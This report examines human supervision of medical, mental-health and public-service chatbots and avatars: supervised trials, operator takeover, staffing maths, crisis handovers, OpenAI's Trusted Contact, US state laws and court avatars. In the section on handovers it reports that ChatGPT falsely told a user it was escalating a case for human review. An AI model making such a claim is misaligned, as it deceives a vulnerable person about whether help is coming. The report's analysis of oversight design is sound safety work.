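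One of seven physicians watched each chat from beginning to end over a video call, where the patient shared their screen. The physician switched off their own camera and microphone once the chat began. They were instructed to stop the chat if they feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI was seriously distressing the patient, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician came back on the call to debrief the patient, answer questions and correct anything AMIE had got wrong.

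No supervisor stopped a chat, but in three cases the supervisor added something during the chat or at the end. One asked further questions and ruled out an emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The first two filled gaps that a supervisor looking only for errors might have let pass.

The study shows that a clinic can run this arrangement, but 100 uneventful chats prove little about rare harm. If one chat in 200 needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no such chat in 100. The researchers also switched to a faster model after 50 chats because replies had become slow, so each version was used with only about 50 patients.

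The study also excluded many of the patients most likely to need their chat stopped: people who needed emergency care, pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Even so, two patients wanted help with an excluded subject once they began chatting, though the clinic had recorded a different reason for their appointments. Screening patients at booking therefore does not remove the need to triage them again during the conversation.

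Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged some of them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a chatbot's answers less safe. A service that later removed the supervisor might therefore see behaviour that the study did not test.

Supervisors can act only on problems they can recognise at the time. In 10 of the 98 cases with a follow-up diagnosis, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include that diagnosis or anything very close to it. The researchers established the diagnosis from records eight weeks after the appointment, so a supervisor could hardly have stopped the chat because of the omission. The appointment was the main protection against a wrong diagnosis, but in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

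This form of supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time, because one physician gives one patient their full attention and a second clinician then sees the same patient. It also limits who can use the service. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Over half of the clinic's urgent-care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants reported being 50 or older. A hospital could remove part of this barrier by giving supervisors their own view of the chat, so patients could use a phone and would not have to share their screen.

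### Checking replies after they have gone out

Alan, a French health insurer, lets its doctors review a chatbot's messages a few minutes after they are sent. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company added the chatbot, called Mo, to a service in which members already sent questions to doctors. A general practitioner (GP) must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any moment, even while it is writing a reply, and Mo never rejoins that conversation. The GP can also hide a message from the patient, but must then take over. After every conversation with Mo, the GP contacts the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

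Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. The GPs rated 45 of them as poor and hid another three, apparently before they did any harm. The GPs flagged one of the 298 completed conversations for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Mo had first set aside 41% of all conversations because they concerned insurance and administration or because the member showed signs of mental distress. The GPs who supervised Mo also supplied the ratings, so if a GP missed an error, the study would have counted the message as good.

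The study's response times suggest that a whole conversation could end before the GP had to rate Mo's first message. Where Alan offered Mo, the median reply took 0.2 minutes and patients took a median of 1.1 minutes to answer. At roughly 1.3 minutes per round, about 11 rounds fit into the 15 minutes the GP had to rate a message, and Mo sent only about four messages per conversation. A GP already at the screen might step in much sooner.

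The potential harm in those 15 minutes depends on the advice. If the chatbot says a rash is probably eczema and a GP then disagrees, the delay does little harm. If it wrongly tells someone to take a double dose, they may swallow it within a minute. If it tells someone with chest pain that it can wait until morning, they may already be asleep when the GP reaches the message.

Hiding a message does not help a patient who has already acted on it. Alan's GPs can still reach that patient because members have given their contact details, but an anonymous helpline could not unless it asked for a telephone number at the start. A service could also borrow from g-AMIE by having a clinician approve any advice to take, stop or change a medicine, or to wait before getting help, before the patient sees it.

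Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had a similar arrangement in a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The half who used the chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. This resembles fast review after the fact more than supervision by someone who can interrupt.

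In C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it had given medical advice. Participants who used the chatbot, Therabot, sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff had to read about 2,000 replies for each one they corrected. That correction rate is low, but it includes only the errors staff noticed. The safety concerns arose from what participants had said about themselves, so someone would have had to respond to them even if Therabot had made no mistakes.

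Participants used Therabot more at times when people tend to feel unwell, such as the middle of the night. Michael Heinz, who led the study, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, personally monitored all the messages. A research team can manage that for about a hundred participants over several weeks, but a public service would need a night shift. It should work out the cost before citing the trial as evidence that its own chatbot is safe.

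The three systems cannot be ranked by their number of interventions, because each study counted something different. AMIE's supervisors recorded when they stopped a conversation, Mo's GPs graded messages, and Therabot's staff counted how often they contacted someone. The chatbots also had different users, and only Therabot's trial was designed for people with mental illness.

### How an operator takes over from an avatar

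Researchers in Japan have worked out in the most detail how a person takes over from an AI, mainly for conversational avatars. The national programme behind much of this work aims to have avatars handle the routine part of a task and a remote operator step in only when necessary, so that one person can run several avatars at once (Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana, 2025, *Cybernetic Avatar*).

*Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations* (Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version in which one operator covered three users. Each user talked about whatever they liked, while the software listened, made short replies and asked an occasional question. In a pilot with two groups of nine students, those who had an operator in the background rated the conversation higher for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction than those who had only the software.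 Because the groups were so small, this is only preliminary evidence that the idea can work.

**Detecting the problem** was the operators' job in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024). They were told to step in whenever they felt that a conversation was failing. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than one without an operator. The researchers suggest that the operators were unused to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when they were needed. This also makes the result from Boston harder to interpret, since a supervisor who stops nothing may have seen no danger or may have hesitated. AMIE's supervisors had training and written criteria, which should have helped, but only a drill with a staged emergency would show how quickly they would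 act.

Kawai and colleagues then had the software prompt the operator when the user was silent for more than four seconds, gave two very short answers in a row, or received either three stock replies in a row or four replies with no emotion or follow-up question. They compared this version with a fully automatic system and a fully human one, with 20 students each. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times in eight minutes and spoke for about three seconds each time. Participants found the prompted version significantly more empathetic and interested than the automatic one, but not clearly more natural, satisfying or well timed. The fully human version scored highest on everything. The same operator, who knew the purpose of the experiment, ran every prompted session, so other operators might do worse.

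Those prompts detect boredom, which is a poor guide to danger. To catch a question like the one about the missed tablet, a hospital would need alerts based on the subject and on what users say about themselves. It should also let users call for a person. Kawai and colleagues allowed the operator to take over only when prompted, which made the experiment cleaner but would be dangerous on a helpline. An operator who hears someone mention an overdose must be able to act without waiting for the software.

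Unreliable detection also wastes the operator's attention. Kawahara and colleagues trained one model to recognise unsuitable replies and another to recognise bored users. The models were right 68.4% and 70.0% of the time, respectively. Suppose 10 minutes in every 100 need a person, and a detector correctly classifies 70% of those minutes and 70% of the rest. It would flag 7 of the 10 minutes and 27 of the other 90, so about four in five alerts would be false, and it would miss 3 minutes that needed a person. Current language models can probably do better, but a service should measure both false alerts and missed problems on its own conversations.

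The alert should include the reason it was sent. In Kawahara's system, the operator gets ten seconds' notice of a switch, along with the type of breakdown that caused it. A hospital's alert could read "rivaroxaban dose, start date unknown", so the pharmacist would know what to ask before reading anything else.

**Catching up** is harder for an operator who has been following other conversations. Kawahara's screen highlights the names of people and places in each transcript, and Kawai's adds live video and sound. Those details suit casual conversation, but a pharmacist would need to see the AI's last piece of advice and the facts it relied on. Kawahara and colleagues propose an automatic summary, which would save time but could omit a fact the operator needs, so the operator should also have the latest messages in full.

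**Before the operator takes over**, the AI must stop speaking, or the user will hear two advisers at once. In Kawai's system, the operator clicks a microphone button and speaks through the avatar, whose lips follow the words. Software makes the operator's voice resemble the avatar's, though participants could easily hear the difference. If the AI has given wrong advice, the operator should say plainly that it was wrong. Otherwise, if the change of speaker is smooth, the user might think the same adviser is adding a detail and follow both pieces of advice.

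**Returning control** is simple in the Japanese systems. Kawai's operator makes a short remark and clicks the button again, while Kawahara's software checks every minute who should be speaking. Alan's rule that Mo never returns is safer after a serious error, because the AI might repeat the mistake or contradict the correction. But a GP who has taken over must then stay until the conversation ends, and can cover fewer other patients.

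### Remote operators in public places

Much of the work since 2025 has been in settings where mistakes matter less than in a hospital. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, found that researchers still have people share control with robots that run on language models, partly to deal with conversational breakdowns and inappropriate replies. So better language models have not removed the need for an operator in these experiments.

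Toshima Ward in Tokyo began piloting an AI avatar at the information counter of its main office on 15 June 2026. The avatar speaks Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean, and remote operators take over when it cannot resolve an enquiry (PR Times' *Toshima Ward Launches AI Avatar Pilot Experiment at 1st-Floor Information Counter!* (2026)). An information counter is a sensible place to learn how often visitors need an operator. But only unresolved enquiries reach an operator, so the ward will not learn from the pilot how many visitors leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

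Another Tokyo project started with people, with AI planned for later. From October to December 2025, the robotics company avatarin had staff at one base serve several municipal sites through remote-controlled robots. The company reported high user satisfaction and now intends to combine automated answers with remote human help (PR Times (2026)). This order helps a sensitive service because, by the time the AI starts answering, the operators already know the work and the organisation has a record of what people ask and how long a good answer takes.

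*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka that reversed the usual takeover: a person led the conversation and could call in an AI. An operator talked to visitors through one robot while a second, autonomous robot stood by. The operator could press a button to have the second robot ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different or support what the operator had said. A language model then composed the remark from the whole conversation so far. When a person leads, the AI has fewer chances to make mistakes that go unnoticed. But the operator doesn't approve the remark in advance by pressing the button, because the operator chooses only the kind of remark and not its wording.

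The Expo system was mainly a demonstration of audio technology, but an avatar at a hospital entrance would face the same problem. In a noisy hall, the robot's microphones pick up everyone nearby, along with the operator's own voice from the robot's loudspeaker. The software had to remove that echo and follow the visitor's position so that the operator could hear the right person. If an avatar mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the operator can correct it only if they heard the visitor correctly.

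Remote work could also help with staffing at night. The Japanese convenience store chain Lawson has tried remote cashiers, who appear to customers as animated characters, at 28 of its more than 11,000 shops. Its president wants to hire in places with large time differences from Japan, such as Brazil and New York (The Star's *Short on workers, Japan retailer hires remote cashiers living overseas* (2025)). A helpline could cover nights with staff in places where it is daytime. They would need to speak the users' language well and know the services in the users' area, and they might need a licence there to give medical advice.

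### How many conversations one operator can cover

Kawahara and colleagues suggest that one operator can deal with five customers at a time if software handles 80% of the dialogue. That is right on average, because five customers who each need a fifth of the operator's time add up to one full-time job. But sometimes several customers will need the operator at once.

Let *n* be the number of conversations and *p* the share of the time for which each one needs the operator. The chance that nobody needs the operator at a given moment is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that exactly one person does is *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The remaining possibility is that two or more people need the operator at once:

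1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

When four conversations each need the operator 10% of the time, the chance that none need the operator at a given moment is 65.6%, the chance that exactly one does is 29.2%, and the chance that two or more do is 5.2%. The table gives this last figure for other cases.

| Conversations per operator | Each needs the operator 5% of the time | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
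|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 8% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% | 62% |

In Kawahara's example of five customers and 80% automation, two or more people would therefore need the operator 26% of the time.

These percentages understate how often a user in trouble will need the operator at the same time as someone else. With four conversations that each need the operator 10% of the time, when one user needs help, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 27%. With ten conversations it is 61%. A manager who reads "5% of the time" might accept the risk without realising that more than a quarter of the moments when a user needs help fall within that 5%.

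The formula assumes that one user's need for help doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption often fails when demand for help is highest. A faulty update from the supplier can disrupt every conversation at once, and news of a medicine recall can bring dozens of worried patients to the chat within an hour. The formula also ignores queues. If a user has to wait, their problem is still unresolved when the next one arises, so the real overlap will be larger than the table shows.

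*p* has to include everything the operator does for a conversation. Kawai's operator spoke for an average of 18.5 seconds in each eight-minute session, or about 4% of the time. If the operator also spent ten seconds catching up before each takeover, a session with 4.5 takeovers would occupy the operator for about 13% of the time. A rule like Alan's, under which the AI never returns, would raise the figure further. An organisation can measure *p* in a pilot with one operator per conversation before it decides how many conversations each operator should have.

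Operators who share their conversations can cover more than operators who work separately. Suppose two operators each watch five conversations, and each conversation needs an operator 10% of the time. About 16% of the time, at least one operator will have two or more users who need help at once. If the operators share all ten conversations, they run short only when three or more users need help at once, which happens 7% of the time. Neighbouring councils that each employ one operator at night could benefit in the same way by sharing their operators.

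Some users will still have to wait, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the AI does in the meantime. Kawahara and colleagues have it make small talk, which is reasonable for a lonely person. A chatbot that has just given wrong medical advice should stop advising, tell the user not to act on the last answer and explain that a person is coming. The operator's screen should also rank users by danger, so that someone who may have taken an overdose does not wait behind someone who has only gone quiet.

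Even when no conversation needs a takeover, the operator has limited time to read. At Mo's pace of about one reply every 1.3 minutes, four conversations produce a new reply about every 20 seconds, and ten produce one about every 8 seconds. An operator might manage to skim the replies from four conversations. With ten, the operator could not check replies against anyone's medical record and would in practice rely on the software's alerts to know when to step in.

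## Getting a person in danger to human help

An operator who takes over a conversation can correct bad advice and find out what has happened, but cannot help the user in person. When a life may be at risk, the service usually has to hand the user over to a crisis line, an ambulance crew or someone they know. If no operator is on duty, this handover is the only protection the service can offer.

Suppose a man writes to a city's housing chatbot at two in the morning. He asks whether he can still respond to an eviction notice, then adds that it won't matter after tonight.

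### Five links that can each fail

Five things have to happen before this man gets help, and the service can check each of them separately.

| Link | How it can fail for this man | What the service should record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | The chatbot answers the question about the notice and ignores the rest | Conversations it flagged, and those a later reviewer thinks it should have flagged |
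| Decide what to do | The flag sits in a queue until the office opens | Time from flag to decision |
| Reach a person | The crisis line is busy, or the person on call is asleep | Time until somebody answers |
| Pass on the context | He has to explain everything again, and gives up | Whether the responder received a summary and a way to contact him |
| Confirm contact | Everyone assumes that somebody else has spoken to him | The name of the person who spoke to him, and when |

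If each of the five links works nine times in ten, and failures are independent, only about 59 in 100 people will reach human help (0.9<sup>5</sup>). A perfect detector would raise that to about 66. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a service shouldn't spend its whole budget on detection and leave no one to answer the telephone at night.

Danger has to be detected first, and that depends on someone deciding to look for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. In May 2026 OpenAI described an update that helps ChatGPT recognise danger building within and across conversations, partly by keeping safety summaries of earlier ones. A housing chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations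 would have only the man's one sentence to go on.

### Why showing a telephone number is not a handover

The easiest response to a user in danger is to display a crisis line number. Every service should do this, because it costs almost nothing and some people will call. But it leaves most of the steps to the user, who has to notice the number, want to call it, find somewhere private, wait for an answer and tell their story from the beginning. The service doesn't know whether the user did any of this, so it should record that it gave them a number, not that it handed them over to a person.

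Software can make it easier to call for help. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI planned one-click access to emergency services and was exploring ways to connect users with licensed therapists. A button saves a frightened person from having to copy a number, but clicking it doesn't prove that anyone answered.

In a fuller handover, the chatbot asks the man whether it may connect him, opens the call or chat, and, if he agrees, sends the responder a short summary. It stays in the conversation until the responder has written or spoken to him. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the system tries the next person on a list. Before launch, the service also needs to agree with clinicians and lawyers on a rule for what staff may do if he refuses help and seems to be in immediate danger.

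While he waits, the chatbot should put the eviction notice aside and ask whether he is in danger right now, where he is, and how someone can reach him if the connection drops. Clinicians should write or approve these questions. The emergency number should stay on the screen throughout, since the models in DistressBench sometimes mentioned a route to help early on but left it out of their last reply. Messages should be short. An avatar should ask whether he can talk aloud, in case he doesn't want somebody in the next room to hear.

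Above all, the chatbot must not claim that help is coming when it isn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, analyzed a long conversation and found that ChatGPT had falsely told a user it was escalating the case for human review, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing company. A newer model may be less likely to invent an escalation, but the software can avoid the risk by keeping a record of the handover and showing the user messages taken from that record, such as "Nobody has answered yet. Trying the second number", instead of letting the model write them.

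### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a feature that covers more of the chain. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. An adult user nominates another adult in the settings. That person has to accept within a week, or the feature stays off.
2. Automated monitoring looks for signs that the user is talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
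3. If it finds them, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. The alert gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without any details or transcripts of the chat.

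The reviewers are a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because no alert goes out unless they act. This protects users from many false alarms, but it makes every alert depend on the team keeping up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group, possibly a different one, that cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

An hour is quick for someone whose condition has been getting worse for weeks, but very slow for someone who has already begun to act. The target also covers only the review. If the man had named his sister and the review took the full hour, the alert would go out at three, and she might not read it until she woke at seven. She would then still have to find him. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and tells people who are worried about immediate safety to call one.

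Some contacts may not realize at first how serious the alert is. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the first message says only that the user "may be going through a difficult time", and that the contact must open further details to see any mention of suicide. A sister who reads only the preview on her locked phone might wait until the weekend to call.

It is reasonable to leave the transcript out of a message to a friend or relative, because people tell a chatbot things about their marriage, health or sexuality that they would not tell the person they nominated. But without it, the contact doesn't know whether the user has a plan or what set off the crisis. A crisis counsellor needs more information, so a hospital or council that hands users over to professionals should send a fuller summary and tell users in advance that it may do so. Leaving out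 the transcript also doesn't keep the conversation fully private, because OpenAI's reviewers read it even if they decide not to send an alert.

The warning in the third step is honest, and it gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first. But it may also lead some people to stop confiding in the chatbot, or to remove the contact before the next crisis. Because the warning comes before the human review, it also reaches people the software flagged by mistake. It is a nuisance for someone writing a novel about suicide and might upset someone who is grieving.

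ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone only if the user has named a contact. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter found that ChatGPT had never told her, her editor or several other users about the feature. It also did not tell a colleague who opened a new account, and when asked directly, it at first said it could not see such a feature. Trusted Contact also did not work in voice mode, although OpenAI said it was working on that.

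OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. It doesn't say in its announcement or on its help page how many alerts it has sent, how quickly the reviewers acted, or how often a contact then spoke to the user. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the feature's design but not its results.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in suicide-prevention focus groups had wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up for Trusted Contact, since they often believe they are a burden to others. Sophie Rottenberg, who told only ChatGPT about hers, might have been one of them. The feature may work best for people who already have somebody to turn to. A public service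 needs a default route to a professional for everyone else. It also can't rely on Trusted Contact, because it is a feature of personal ChatGPT accounts.

Trusted Contact builds on OpenAI's alerts to the parents of teenagers, and tests of those alerts give some reason for concern. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested them after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes a 30-minute conversation on one account in which a tester wrote about needing a plan "to end it".

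Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The two alerts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because 450 prompts are not 450 separate emergencies. When no alert arrives, outsiders also can't tell whether the software failed to detect the danger, a reviewer decided against an alert, or the message was sent but not delivered. OpenAI can find out from its own records, and a hospital running a similar system should be able to do the same.

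### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector will raise many false alarms if few users are in danger. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 conversations, and the user is in danger in 150 of them. Its detector flags 90% of those 150 conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the rest (its specificity).

The detector flags 135 of the 150 people in danger and misses 15. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 99,850 conversations, or 1%. Only about 12% of the roughly 1,130 flags are therefore correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the reviews take about 94 hours.

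The figure of 150 is close to the best-known estimate for a large chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR was still using that estimate in September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rate had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown such signs.

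The match is only rough, because OpenAI counted users over a week, while the example counts conversations, and not everyone who shows these signs is in immediate danger. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the detector in the example checked single messages and signs were this rare, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

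The next table shows what happens to the same 100,000 conversations with different detectors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People in danger missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1 or 2 | 4,993 | 3% | 428 hours |
| 90% | 99% | 15 | 999 | 12% | 94 hours |
| 90% | 99.9% | 15 | 100 | 57% | 20 hours |
| 60% | 99.95% | 60 | 50 | 64% | 12 hours |

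Better software could move a service from the second row to the third, which would cut the reviewers' work by almost four-fifths without missing anyone else. Making the same software stricter instead tends to move the service towards the last row, which a manager who looks only at the share of correct flags would prefer. Reviewers there have little work, but they never learn about 60 people in danger.

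The service can set a different threshold for each action. Showing a crisis number to 5,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so it makes sense to set that threshold very low. Alerting a relative by mistake can damage the user's trust, and sending the police to someone's home can be frightening or worse, so a person should check first unless waiting would be more dangerous. The man who wrote at two in the morning could then get a crisis number and a direct question within seconds, whatever the reviewers decide later.

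Five minutes may also be too short for a review. Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to Chatterjee, and a reviewer who read only the flagged message could miss what made it serious. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one in ten of the 135 correct flags, they would miss another 13 or 14 people. Including the 15 the software missed, no one would try to contact nearly a fifth of the people in danger.

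Night cover can cost more than the reading itself. If the 100,000 conversations took place over a week, a single reviewer post, staffed around the clock, would be busy 56% of the time on average. Filling that post for all 168 hours of the week would take at least four or five full-time staff, plus cover for holidays and sickness. This is another reason for small services to share on-call staff.

If 200 of every 1,000 people who write to a suicide helpline are in danger, the same detector flags 180 of them and only eight others, so 96% of its flags are correct. A supplier that tested its detector on helpline conversations could truthfully quote that figure, but most of the flags would still be false when a council used the product. The council should ask for the sensitivity and specificity, then recalculate the figure with its own estimate of how many of its users are in danger.

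### What crisis-protocol laws require

Several US states now require chatbot companies to prepare for such conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. A company may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also publish the protocol's details on its website.

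SB 243 does not require the company to have a person read the conversation, contact the user or check that the crisis service answered. A person normally answers the hotline, but the user has to call it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives the company a financial reason to show the notice but not to find out what happened next.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referral notices they issued. This will show how often chatbots display the notice, but not how many people got help. A company that displayed 10,000 notices would report the same number whether every user called or none did, and false alarms would raise the count. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular outside audits. Both requirements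 were dropped, though a count of detections would have covered only the first step in getting someone to help.

Eleven states besides California have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require protocols that detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. Some also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

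Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must draw on clinical expertise to decide how the AI provides "additional intervention" when someone still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. As Tobey and colleagues describe Oregon's rule, the AI itself could provide that intervention, so a company would need to check each statute before assuming that "escalation" means involving a person.

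The state laws that clearly require a human are about therapy. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from an app company, lists Rhode Island and Vermont as states with bans like the one in Illinois. These laws govern who may treat a patient, not who responds when someone messages a chatbot.

Many public services will fall outside the companion laws as well. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, and Tobey and colleagues report that every state except Hawaii makes some exception for business or other narrow uses. A hospital chatbot that keeps lonely patients company for weeks might still count as a companion. The housing chatbot probably would not, so SB 243 would not require it to show the man even a crisis line number.

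## Presenting an avatar and telling people who is speaking

Someone in danger needs to know whether a person has seen their message. In calmer conversations too, people decide what to believe and how much to reveal partly based on who they think is there. An organisation therefore has to choose which messages its avatar should deliver, and tell people who wrote them and who may read the replies.

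### Avatars that read out prepared text

In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an avatar that comments on consular matters. According to VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson*, the ministry said the avatar's statements would be "written and verified by real people" and that AI generated only the visual part. The main aim was to save diplomats' time.

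Because staff write the script, the avatar can't invent a rule about passports, as a chatbot might. But it can still read out a staff mistake or an outdated rule, and either could be serious. The week before the launch, Ukraine suspended consular services for men of fighting age living abroad, so a man who misunderstood an announcement might travel home unnecessarily and face the draft.

The ministry also prepared for forgeries. Each genuine video contains a QR code that leads to the same statement on the ministry's website. Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has introduced a digital persona* explains that a video is not authentic if the code is missing or leads to another site. The code also lets viewers read the statement if they missed part of it. But it protects only people who scan it and compare the words, because a forger could copy a real code onto a fake video and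 the link would still open a real ministry page.

Within weeks of the launch, the broadcaster RFE/RL published an interview with the avatar, which Furlong presents in *Ukraine's AI Spokesperson*. If the ministry kept to its rule, staff wrote the answers, but viewers expect interviewees to think of their answers on the spot. An organisation with a scripted avatar should avoid formats that suggest it can converse. Most published accounts of Shi date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of who writes the scripts now.

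Arizona's Supreme Court has used two avatars, Daniel and Victoria, to announce its rulings since March 2025. As Govindarao (2025) reports in *After public backlash over a confusing abortion ruling*, Chief Justice Ann Timmer wanted the court to explain itself better after a 2024 decision on a near-total abortion ban led to protests. The justice who wrote the opinion drafts a news release, and all the justices must approve its wording. That justice and the communications team then turn the release into a script. The avatar video takes about 30 minutes to produce, while an ordinary one can take hours.

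Accounts of who writes the scripts conflict. Tucson Spotlight's *Arizona court criticized for AI death penalty announcement* cites the court's spokesman, Alberto Rodriguez, as saying that people write them without using generative AI. But in Phoenix New Times' *Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with 'dystopian' AI video*, Timmer said she gives ChatGPT the opinion, asks for a version at an eighth-grade reading level, makes "a tweak or two" and sends the result to the other justices, who may change it before they approve it.

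Rodriguez may have been describing an earlier procedure, or what other justices do. But by Timmer's account, the justices are approving an AI draft, which carries the usual risks of approval. They are better placed to catch errors than a pharmacist with a long queue, because they decided the case and several of them read each script. The most likely error is an omission, because simplifying a ruling means leaving out some of its conditions. A court that tells the public that people write its scripts should check that this is still true whenever its staff get a new tool.

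In March 2025, the AI disclaimer was in the text description beneath each video. Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School told Govindarao that it should be more prominent and as hard as possible to remove. If somebody downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, the description is lost, but a label in the picture usually remains.

KGUN 9's *Arizona Supreme Court debuts artificial intelligence court news reporters* reports that the avatars were still in use about a year after their debut. Arizona PBS's *Arizona Supreme Court unveils AI avatars to announce rulings* reports that Timmer would also like an avatar that teaches people how to deal with situations such as a traffic ticket. That would be riskier than announcing rulings, which few viewers have to act on. A driver with a ticket may have a deadline, and a script that is right for most drivers may be wrong for that driver.

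### Approved words from the wrong speaker

On 5 August 2025 the court posted a video in which Daniel announced that it had upheld the death sentence of Jasper Rushing, who had killed his cellmate. People complained about the speaker, a young man in a blue suit with exaggerated blinks and lip movements that didn't quite match the words, but nobody seems to have complained that the summary was wrong. Destiny Garcia of Death Penalty Alternatives for Arizona told Phoenix New Times that the video was "bureaucratic and cold", and that if the court needed a video, actual people should deliver such news.

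Garcia also said that survivors of violence "don't want justice delivered by an algorithm". Two juries had sentenced Rushing to death and the justices had decided the appeal, so people, not an algorithm, had decided the case. The court had created its avatars to help people understand its work, but this one made the justices' decision look as if a machine had made it.

Timmer called the criticism "fair" and said the court might add a warning before such videos or use older, more serious-looking avatars. The court would still announce every decision this way. She defended the flat delivery, saying that it wasn't the court's place to show emotion and that the court aimed to give as neutral an account as possible.

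A human spokesperson can also be neutral, so neutrality is a good reason to read every ruling in the same tone but not to use a computer-generated face. An older avatar would not meet Garcia's objection, since she wanted a person. Timmer had first imagined a real person in the videos, but thought that using a justice might be "kind of unseemly" and would take a long time. The court could have a staff member read the few announcements about death sentences, or publish only the written release. The videos average about 400 views, so the court would lose few viewers.

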